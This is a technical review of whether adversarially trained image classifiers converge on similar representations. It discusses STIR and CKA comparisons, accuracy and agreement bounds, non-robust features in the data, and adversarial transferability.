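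When a robust network is paired with a standard one, agreement depends on which is the reference. With the robust network as the reference, the standard one gives the same label to 56% of the new images. With the standard network as the reference, agreement is 14%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Although the robust network has learned to ignore more small changes, agreement is low here because each new image starts as random pixels, and a standard network can represent an image that still looks like noise as if it were a photograph. Nanda and colleagues call such invariances "bad" and suggest that robust networks lack them.

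These results fit less well with Jones's statement that making an architecture more robust makes it more similar to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other one is. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a standard network was less similar to a robust network than to another standard one, by both STIR and CKA. One possible reason is that two standard ResNet-18s already have nearly identical representations of ordinary images, while Jones and colleagues compared different architectures, which had more room to become similar. The datasets also differ.

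The two groups' scores also differ slightly, though Jones describes them as one measure that both teams proposed at the same time. Jones and colleagues compare two networks' representations of the same inverted images, so their score, unlike STIR, can be high only if the networks arrange their representations in a similar way.

Nanda and colleagues also tested intermediate robustness. They trained one network against a ten-step attack and another against a one-step attack, and compared both with a standard network.

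| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step attack | 80.4% | 51.5% |
| One-step attack | 87.2% | 34.6% |
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.0% |

STIR between the two robust networks was 0.93 with the more robust one as the reference and 0.86 with the other. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.52 between either of them and the standard network. In every pair, the score was higher when the more robust network was the reference. Even one-step training made a network much more similar to the ten-step network than to the standard one.

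### What the worst case limits

Worst-case STIR was about as low for pairs of robust networks as for pairs of standard ones. If two robust networks had learned the same features and ignored the same changes, no image could match the original in one network's representation and differ sharply from it in the other's. Such images exist, so a strict form of the modified universality hypothesis is false for these networks.

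However, the images on which robust pairs disagreed were farther from the originals, at an average L2 distance of about 17, compared with 8.6 for standard pairs. If these distances use the same pixel scale as the attacks in training, the images for robust pairs lie far outside the ε of 1 that the networks were trained to withstand. Adversarial training only constrains how a network treats images within ε of its training images, so it does not directly make two networks agree on images that far away.

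### Data, depth and architecture

More training data also makes networks share more invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000, and compared each network with the one before it. STIR rose and then leveled off, for both standard and adversarial training. More data can therefore also narrow the possible solutions, though these tests did not compare independent networks trained on the same images.

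The difference between standard and robust networks was largest in the later layers. Two standard networks with different initializations shared most of their invariances in the early layers but fewer in the later ones. After adversarial training, the proportion shared was almost equally high in every layer. Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-18, VGG-16 (an older design without shortcut connections between layers), and deeper versions of both.

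Adversarial training also increased the invariances shared by networks trained on different tasks. Nanda and colleagues reported in a talk that the final layers of two standard ResNet-18s, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), shared almost no invariances. Robust training raised STIR substantially at every layer. Since the two networks had learned from different photographs and labels, at least part of the increase must come from the robust training itself.

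The most relevant test of the claim that architecture matters little compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19 at the layer before the classifier. The standard ResNets shared more invariances with one another than with the standard VGG networks, but STIR was high among robust networks even across the two families. Scores fell whenever one network was robust and the other standard. The ResNets may share more invariances with one another because their shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry forward the widely shared invariances of early layers. This result is broader than the one for two ResNet-18s, but it still covers only two families of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

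### Which changes affect a network most

If robust networks use the same features, they should be sensitive to the same changes to their input. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, tested this with 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50. They used each network's activations to predict how strongly areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies or scenes would react to a photograph. They then calculated which small changes to the photograph would alter each network's predictions the most.

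The standard networks predicted brain activity about equally well, but their most sensitive directions were almost unrelated. The cosine between them was near 0, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The robust networks' directions overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of the standard networks. The cat classifiers show a similar pattern, because a linear classifier is most sensitive in the direction given by its weights. The classifiers (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, while the balanced classifier (0.5, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.71 with either of them and 1 with another balanced classifier.

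Perturbations made for the standard networks had little effect on the robust ones. Those made for robust networks transferred better, though they affected other networks less than the one they targeted. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that transfer is strongest from one robust network to another, and attributes this to features that robust networks share. In McNeal and Ratan Murty's experiment, however, all the robust networks were ResNet-50s, while the standard ones had many architectures, so some of the robust networks' greater overlap may come from their shared architecture.

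Robust classifiers may even become more like networks that don't classify. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared published CIFAR-10 classifiers with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The more robust classifiers tended to have representations more similar to the diffusion model's. But the paper notes that these classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary images, which could explain the trend. Many had also trained on large numbers of synthetic images.

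### Different ways to become robust

The high STIR scores so far come from networks trained with the same form of adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues also tried two variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES trains on ordinary images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's prediction. MART gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. ResNet-18s trained with the three methods had similar accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, but STIR between networks trained with different methods was mostly around 0.5. Only plain adversarial training and TRADES produced networks with much in common. The scores were considerably higher for VGG-16, although networks from plain adversarial training and MART still had less in common.

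This is the most direct evidence that training conditions matter. It also helps to interpret the score of 0.93 for two networks trained with the same method. If robustness to small changes were enough to produce a high STIR, equally robust networks should have scored high whatever their training method. Some of the similarity between robust networks must therefore come from the method itself. It is unclear how strongly TRADES and MART favored robustness in these experiments, because the paper gives two values, 0.1 and 1.0, for the setting that controls this.

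In a smaller experiment, the choice of attack used in training also affected a network's representations. For *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small networks on MNIST digits against three kinds of one-step attack at five sizes, plus three standard networks. They measured how far an attack moved each image's representation, relative to the typical distance between images. Representations moved less in every robust network than in the standard ones, but how far they moved depended on the training attack.

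Ismalej and colleagues used one attack that shifted every pixel by ε and a weaker one that shifted only the most influential pixel by ε and the others by less. Networks trained against the weaker attack lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on, but their representations moved the most on average across all the attacks at the three largest sizes. Under the strongest every-pixel attack, they lost 72 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 33 for networks trained against that attack and 86 for standard networks. The attacks were matched by ε rather than by the total change to the image, so the networks may differ because some faced harder training rather than because each kind of attack leads to its own features.

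## The view that the convergence is only partial

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde and colleagues tested the modified universality hypothesis and concluded that robust networks converge only in some respects. Similarity on inverted images rises with robustness on every dataset they tried. On ordinary images, representations become clearly more similar only on ImageNet, and more robust networks agree on labels less often.

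### The networks and the comparisons

All the networks were convolutional, and the robust ones were trained against L2 attacks. Klabunde and colleagues used seven architectures for the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They used four of these for ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The values of ε were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where they stopped at 1 because the images are small. They compared only networks with the same dataset and the same ε. The ImageNet100 results rest on few comparisons, because four architectures make only six pairs, compared with 21 for all seven.

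For each pair, they calculated four measures of representational similarity (CKA, Procrustes distance, nearest-neighbor overlap and topology divergence) and two of predictive similarity (prediction agreement and Jensen-Shannon divergence), once with ordinary images and once with inverted ones.

They changed each starting image in three steps, while the original inversion by Jones and colleagues took 2,000. Three steps may leave the representation some distance from its target, so the two groups' scores on inverted images are not directly comparable.

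### What rose with robustness and what did not

On inverted images, representational similarity rose with ε on all three datasets. Predictions on these images also became more similar on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Some of this increase in similarity may be due to inversion changing images more when it is done with robust networks. Even the most robust networks differed noticeably.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, representational similarity rose with ε under all four measures, so the original finding is unlikely to be an artifact of CKA. On the other two datasets, ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, however, only nearest-neighbor overlap had a statistically significant correlation with ε. Similarity was high on ImageNet100 and low on CIFAR-10.

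There are reasons to interpret this failure cautiously. If the standard networks on ImageNet100 already have similar representations, their similarity has little room to rise. On CIFAR-10, the networks differed a lot in accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues trained them with almost the same settings as for ImageNet, and the standard ResNeXt-50 reached only 81.45%, compared with 94.22% for DenseNet-161. At an ε of 1, accuracy ranged from 57.48% to 86.14%. Some networks may have trained badly, and a badly trained network may represent images differently from a well-trained one, regardless of robustness.

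The ε used in training is also an imperfect guide to how robust a network is. The ImageNet DenseNet-161 trained with an ε of 1 was 60.12% accurate on unaltered images and 13.33% accurate under attack. The one trained with an ε of 3 was more accurate on both, at 66.12% and 62.72%. Networks like these add noise to any trend across the levels of ε, but that noise can't explain why the trend was clear on ImageNet and missing elsewhere.

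The strongest evidence against the hypothesis is that more robust networks agreed less, on average, on the labels of ordinary images. If they were converging on one solution, they should have agreed more. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also accounts for the networks' confidence, showed no convergence either, and it varied more from pair to pair as ε rose.

### Similar representations, different labels

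Two networks can have more similar representations and yet agree less. To find out why, Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the networks might represent most images alike, which would raise the average similarity, but not the ones on which they disagree. For the ImageNet networks with an ε of 3, they calculated similarity separately for images that both networks labeled the same and images that they labeled differently.

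The representations were more similar for the images that the networks labeled differently, as measured by CKA, Procrustes distance and topology divergence. Nearest-neighbor overlap was lower for those images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbor out of ten. Klabunde and colleagues concluded that differences this small could not explain so much disagreement, and that the cause had to be in the classifiers.

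That inference is plausible but not airtight. One problem is that the two groups of images probably differed in size, and CKA is sensitive to size. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrate in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that the usual formula gives high scores even to unrelated random numbers when there are few images per unit. For two layers with P units each and N images, an approximation they cite puts the score for random numbers at:

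$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

Suppose two networks with 2,048 units each disagree on 3,000 of 10,000 images. Random activations would have a CKA score of about 0.41 on those 3,000 images and 0.23 on the other 7,000. Real activations are far from random, so the distortion could be much smaller, but it would be in the direction that Klabunde and colleagues found surprising. The CKA formula they give does not correct for it. Procrustes distance has a similar weakness, because a rotation can align a few points more easily than many.

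CKA's insensitivity to directions where activations vary little could matter here too. According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), a direction's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance, while its influence on a score closely related to Procrustes distance grows only in proportion to its variance. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, it counts 10,000 times as much in CKA and 100 times as much in the other score.

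*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example in which directions were deleted from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those along which its activations varied least. CKA did not change detectably until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the remaining directions had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance changed detectably once about 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%.

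So these scores may not match how similar the networks' predictions are. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ReSi*, a set of tests for similarity measures. They trained ten networks of each architecture that differed only in their random seed, then checked whether pairs with more similar representations also had more similar outputs. For standard ResNet-18s on ImageNet100, the rank correlation was 0.36 for nearest-neighbor overlap, 0.30 for CKA, 0.24 for Procrustes distance and −0.18 for topology divergence. A perfect match would be 1, so none of these measures is a good substitute for comparing the predictions themselves.

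### Retraining only the classifier

Two networks with identical representations can still disagree because their classifiers differ. Suppose both networks have one unit for cat ears and one for a cat's tail. One classifier has weights of 0.8 on the ears and 0.2 on the tail, and the other has the reverse. Both label ordinary cats and toucans correctly, and both withstand an L2 attack on the two features with an ε of 1.2. But if a cat's tail is mostly hidden, so that the ear unit outputs 1 and the tail unit −0.5, the weighted sums are 0.7 and −0.2, and the first network labels it a cat while the second labels it a toucan.

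Klabunde and colleagues tested this explanation on the ImageNet networks with an ε of 3. They replaced each network's classifier with a new linear layer with random weights, and trained only that layer for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) on ordinary images. The new classifiers were less accurate and less robust than the originals, but they agreed with one another more than the original robust classifiers did, and even more than the classifiers of standard networks. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

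They suggest that training ended before the original classifiers could reach similar weights. Earlier research found that layers near the input settle first during training and layers near the output last, so the classifiers of two robust networks would receive similar inputs only late in training.

There is a mathematical reason to expect new classifiers to agree when representations are similar. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) worked it out in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Assign a random number to every image. For each network, find the weighted sum of activations that best reproduces those numbers, with a penalty on large weights. With A and B as the two tables of activations, and u and v as the best weights for each, linear CKA turns out to be the average alignment of the two results over many such random tasks:

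$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Au,\,Bv\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|Au\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Bv\|^2}}$$

A high CKA therefore means that freshly fitted weighted sums tend to give similar outputs in both networks. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that these outputs are close on average, though the reverse doesn't always hold. But the equation describes an average over random tasks, and sorting photographs into 1,000 particular classes is a single task. The equation also assumes that the weights are the best ones for a fixed representation. The original classifiers learned their weights while the representation was still changing, so the equation doesn't imply that they agree.

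Almudévar and Ortega (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They prove that two representations with the same information about the input support the same predictions on any task defined by the input, provided that each classifier extracts all the relevant information, which actual classifiers may not do. In simulations with networks made only of linear layers, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) likewise found that one network's activations could predict another's well even when the two computed different functions.

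The retraining experiment shows that the representations of robust networks can support much more consistent labels than their original classifiers produce. It doesn't show that robustness is the reason, because Klabunde and colleagues retrained classifiers only for robust networks. Standard networks might also have agreed more with new classifiers. When a linear classifier is trained on a fixed representation, there is a single lowest loss, so the random starting weights matter little. Training all the classifiers this way, with the same settings, could make them more consistent whether or not the networks are robust.

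The experiment also does not isolate the effect of too little time. The new classifiers were trained on ordinary images and the originals on attacked ones, so both the timing and the goal of training changed. Retraining on attacked images would have separated the two effects. It would also have shown whether networks can agree more without becoming less robust.

### Does lower accuracy explain the disagreement?

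Part of the fall in agreement may simply reflect the lower accuracy of robust networks on ordinary images. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) give the limits that accuracy sets on agreement in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*. For two networks with accuracies a and b, they amount to:

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{agreement}\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

The upper limit holds because two networks that always agreed would have the same accuracy. The lower limit holds because the two networks' mistakes cover at most a share (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the images, and on all the others both networks are right and so agree.

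Minimum agreement is an extreme case, since it requires the networks never to make a mistake on the same image, or at least never the same mistake. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) offers a less extreme baseline, in which the two networks' mistakes are independent and all wrong labels are equally likely. With C classes, the expected agreement is then:

$$ab+\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{C-1}$$

The table applies these formulas to the accuracies that Klabunde and colleagues list for their networks and averages the results over all pairs.

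| Dataset | ε | Mean accuracy | Minimum agreement | Agreement with independent mistakes | Maximum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0 | 75.6% | 51.1% | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 63.0% | 26.1% | 39.7% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 0 | 81.3% | 62.7% | 66.2% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet100 | 3 | 70.5% | 40.9% | 49.7% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 88.0% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 69.7% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 86.1% |

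Klabunde and colleagues compared their results mainly with the maximum agreement that the networks' accuracies allowed. Accuracy varies more between robust architectures than between standard ones. On ImageNet, it ranged from 69.80% to 77.91% for the standard networks and from 53.11% to 69.67% for the robust networks at an ε of 3. This wider spread lowered the maximum only from 96.8% to 93.0% on average, and actual agreement was well below that. The larger differences in accuracy therefore cannot account for all of the disagreement. The wider spread is itself evidence against a strict form of the hypothesis, because networks that had converged on one solution would be equally accurate.

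However, the maximum has little bearing on the objection that lower accuracy permits more disagreement. On ImageNet, the minimum falls by 25 percentage points and the independent baseline by more than 17. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that agreement rises with robustness when measured relative to the range between the minimum and the maximum. If the standard ImageNet networks agreed on 80% of images, for example, they would be 63% of the way from their minimum to their maximum. The robust networks would be equally far along their own range if they agreed on only 68%, so raw agreement could fall by almost 12 points with no change in agreement relative to the range.

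They give this correction little weight because the minimum is so unrealistic. That is a fair point, but raw agreement is still a poor test of whether robustness makes networks more alike. It is better suited to the more practical question of whether one robust network could replace another without changing the labels. By that standard, the robust networks are clearly less interchangeable than the standard ones.

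Results from standard networks suggest how far agreement would fall because of lower accuracy alone. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number images. The share of test images on which two networks disagreed was nearly equal to the share that one of them got wrong, even when both had trained on the same images. They proved that the two shares should match on average if the networks as a group are well calibrated, meaning that when 70% of them choose a label, it is correct about 70% of the time. If the same held for the ImageNet networks above, the additional mistakes alone would lower average agreement from about 76% to 63%.

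This is only a rough guide, since those networks were not robust and shared the same architecture. The match also doesn't always hold. Klabunde and Lemmerich trained networks to classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one dataset, networks with an error rate of about 31% disagreed on only 7% to 10% of the items. Still, disagreement and error rates were highly correlated across their experiments.

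The retraining experiment is a better reply to the objection than the comparison with the maximum. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which left more room for disagreement, but they agreed more, so low accuracy evidently does not prevent robust networks from agreeing. Networks can agree more often than they are correct only if they share mistakes. If two networks are each 60% accurate and agree on 80% of images, for example, they must give the same wrong label to at least 20%. Yet this does not show what caused the original fall. The original classifiers may have made more mistakes, and fewer of the same ones, because each had learned its own weights.

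Separate experiments suggest that much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training is lost in the same way by every network. In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on separate halves of the same dataset and split their average squared error into bias, the error of the networks' average output, and variance, the spread of individual outputs around that average. The variance also measures how much the networks differ, because the expected squared difference between the outputs of two such networks is twice the variance.

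On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, bias rose steadily with ε and made up most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the ε at which the networks could no longer fit all their attacked training images. Beyond that point, the outputs of different networks became more similar even as their accuracy kept falling.

Variance and agreement can both fall, because squared differences depend on confidence. If one network gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives the reverse, the squared difference is 1.28. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, again reversed, it is only 0.02, but the networks still choose different labels. Part of the fall in variance could therefore come from less confident outputs.

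## The view that robust training filters features already in the data

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the difference between standard and robust networks to non-robust features in the data. Networks learn to rely on these features in standard training because they improve accuracy, but adversarial perturbations can make them misleading, so adversarial training leads networks to discard them. Robust networks would then use a smaller set of features, which could make them more similar to one another.

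### Predictive features that a small change can flip

The formal definitions cover a task with two classes, labeled 1 and −1. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature f so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label y:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst perturbation that ε allows:

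$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

A faint pattern can be as useful as a strong one on unperturbed images and still fail under attack. Suppose a feature measures an image's position along one direction in the space of pixel values, and images have a standard deviation of σ along that direction. Scaling the feature to a variance of 1 divides it by σ, so an L2 perturbation of size ε can change it by ε/σ. If the feature's usefulness is ρ without an attack, it is ρ − ε/σ under attack. With ρ at 0.6 and ε at 0.5, a strong pattern with a σ of 5 keeps a usefulness of 0.5. A faint pattern with a σ of 0.5 drops to −0.4, so under attack it is evidence for the wrong class.

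Ilyas and colleagues also calculated what robust training does in a simple case, where each class has a bell-shaped distribution around its own average. The best standard classifier divides the distance between the averages along each direction by the variance σ² along it. For small ε, training against L2 attacks replaces that variance with a larger one:

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

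The term 1/λ grows with ε. Suppose one direction has class averages at 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, and a fainter one has averages at 0.1 and −0.1 and a variance of 0.01. They separate the classes equally well and contribute equally to the standard classifier's decision. When 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the faint direction contributes less than a tenth as much as the strong one. In this model, robust training filters out faint features gradually, reducing their weight further as ε grows.

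### Ordinary training on filtered images

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing those features from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked another image at random, altered it until a robust network represented the two similarly, and gave the altered image the training image's label. The features that the robust network uses then match the label, while the rest of the altered image is unrelated to it.

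They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with images inverted through a standard network.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Under attack, L2 ε of 0.25 | Under attack, L2 ε of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
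| Standard, images inverted through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images inverted through a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A new network trained on the images inverted through a robust network became substantially robust, while one trained on the control images gained almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network used for inversion, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

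Still, the new network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the loss came from the difference between inverted and real images. At an ε of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was about 62% on new inverted images and 48% on real ones. The gap between the two networks is much wider under L-infinity attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that at an ε of 8, robust accuracy was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and 2.0% for one trained on its inverted images.

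There are two explanations for this gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, conclude that the data are only one source of vulnerability, so filtering them cannot be enough. Crawford and colleagues think that non-robust features came back. When they inverted images through the new network, the results looked like those from a standard network, with little visible trace of the target. A training set does not determine which features a network learns from it. For example, a network trained on pictures of whole dogs can learn to rely on the nose alone. If Crawford and colleagues are right, the filtering depends on the attacks during training, and no set of images can fully replace those attacks.

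### Ordinary training on mislabeled images

A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the images look unchanged, so the new labels look wrong. The group then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

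| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with every label shifted to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. To see how wrong labels can teach right answers, suppose that every photograph has a large pattern that people recognize and a faint one that they don't. The perturbation is too small to change the large pattern, but it can change the faint one. In CIFAR-10's order of classes, cats follow birds and deer follow cats, so shifting the labels has this effect:

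| Image | Large pattern | Faint pattern | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, perturbed toward "deer" | cat | deer | deer |
| Bird, perturbed toward "cat" | bird | cat | cat |
| Unaltered cat, used only for testing | cat | cat | none |

In the perturbed images, the faint pattern always matches the new label, so a network that learns to use it will correctly classify an unaltered cat as "cat". The large pattern doesn't help predict random labels, but it predicts shifted labels perfectly during training. A network that relied on it would then be wrong on every test image. For example, it would classify the cat as "deer", because every cat shape in its training set had that label. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels therefore means that the network often relied on the faint pattern even when an obvious one was available.

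As a further check, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then only 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted labels. The filter account predicts this, because a robust network relies on few faint patterns that a perturbation could flip.

The random-label result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small perturbation can nudge a robust feature toward the new label without flipping it. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, and the nudges give it a consistent correlation of 0.1. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that a linear classifier using only robust features could reach 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this way. With shifted labels, the correlation only moves from −1 to −0.9, so the feature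 still points to the wrong class, and Goh's classifier reached just 6.8%. The shifted labels are therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

Eric Wallace, another critic, suggested that the second network may just be learning what the first one had learned, a process called distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the second network learns the first one's features, but argue that it could not classify unaltered photographs unless those features were useful for that task.

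The experiment also works outside everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label version on five sets of small medical images. Accuracy was 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from leakage of the kind Goh found, since the paper did not include a test with shifted labels.

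In the same study, robust training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08% for ordinary images but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% for images with blur, noise and other corruptions. It improved accuracy on corrupted images for four of the five datasets, all except the chest X-rays. Non-robust features therefore seem fragile under many accidental changes as well as under attack.

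### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Some perturbations fool a network without changing any useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network, while ten similar networks still classified the images correctly. The perturbations also rarely transferred to newly trained networks. Under an L2 limit, 1.7% of them produced the intended label in a new network, compared with 82.5% of ordinary perturbations.

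Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on images with ordinary perturbations classified 33.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 2.8% for one trained on images with non-transferring perturbations. The second network gave 70.8% of the photographs the next class's label because, with no useful faint pattern to learn, it had learned the large patterns with their shifted labels.

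Vulnerability can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran built a task of classifying all-black and all-white images, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values of −1 for black and 1 for white, a simple classifier withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 that fit nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, failed under changes of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorized the wrong labels.

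Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial perturbations use real features. They argue that fixing the bugs behind the others would not end the problem, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also think Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since models learned nothing useful from the perturbations that did not transfer.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features is harder to dismiss. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that has the same value on every natural image and differs only on perturbed ones, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition is too loose and rely on the experiments instead. If a feature combined a useful robust part with a useless fragile part, a perturbation would flip only the useless part, and training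 on shifted labels would fail. The training succeeded, so the perturbations must have flipped something useful.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of perturbation are by training four more copies of each network with different initializations. They measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. They treat a score near 0 as the sign of a bug in one particular network. The table shows the share of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

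| L-infinity ε of the attack | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32 | not given | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful perturbations, while larger perturbations mostly change features that the copies share. Changing those shared features took an average L2 perturbation of 1.61 in a robust network, compared with 0.38 in a standard one. This supports the filter account, because the features that remain after adversarial training are much harder to change.

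Robust training also seems to have the separate effect of removing bugs. Crawford and colleagues trained a network to tolerate small changes to its weights rather than its inputs. This reduced the share of bugs at an ε of 1 from 64.3% to 27.8% and made the network somewhat more robust to weak attacks, but a perturbation of only 0.38 was still enough to flip its features. A network can therefore become slightly more robust without changing which features it uses.

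This measure is limited as a test of whether networks learn the same features, because it assumes that copies with different initializations rely on the same features of the data. If one copy had found a useful pattern that the others missed, the measure would count a perturbation of that pattern as a bug. Crawford and colleagues support the assumption by showing that training on perturbations chosen to score low led to accuracy of only 7.8% to 11.3%, about chance level. But this result does not rule out some useful features that only one network has.

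### Non-robust features under other training objectives

All these tests define usefulness by how well a feature predicts labels. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. Using the inversion procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one set of images with robust features and one with non-robust features. They then trained networks on each set with four objectives:

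- labeling images, as in the original experiments
- giving similar representations to altered versions of the same image (contrastive learning)
- filling in hidden parts of an image
- removing noise from an image, as diffusion models do

Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the same objective and original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, although the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 when the objective was labeling. Non-robust features taken from networks with the other three objectives did not carry over well either.

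Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective. This does not contradict the original claim, which was about predicting labels. Their result also depends partly on how the images were made. An image with only non-robust features still looks like the random starting image, and representing a faint pattern that barely affects the missing parts of an image does little to help a network fill them in. The result matters more for the universality hypothesis, because if non-robust features depend on the objective and robust ones do not, networks trained in different ways should have more in common once robust training has removed the non-robust features.

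### Transfer as a measure of shared features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. If two networks rely on the same fragile pattern, a perturbation that changes that pattern fools both. They tested this by training five architectures on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from those images were also more vulnerable, after standard training, to perturbations made for the ResNet-50. Interference between overlapping features is another possible cause of transfer. In either case, the rate of transfer is a rough measure of how much two networks share.

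In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) defined the similarity of two networks as the logarithm of the percentage of images that one gets wrong after a perturbation made for the other, averaged over both directions. They compared 69 ImageNet architectures with accuracies between 79% and 83%, then retrained two of them in different ways. By this measure, standard networks with different architectures are much less similar than networks with the same architecture. The table converts their average scores back to approximate percentages.

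| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 69% | 67% |
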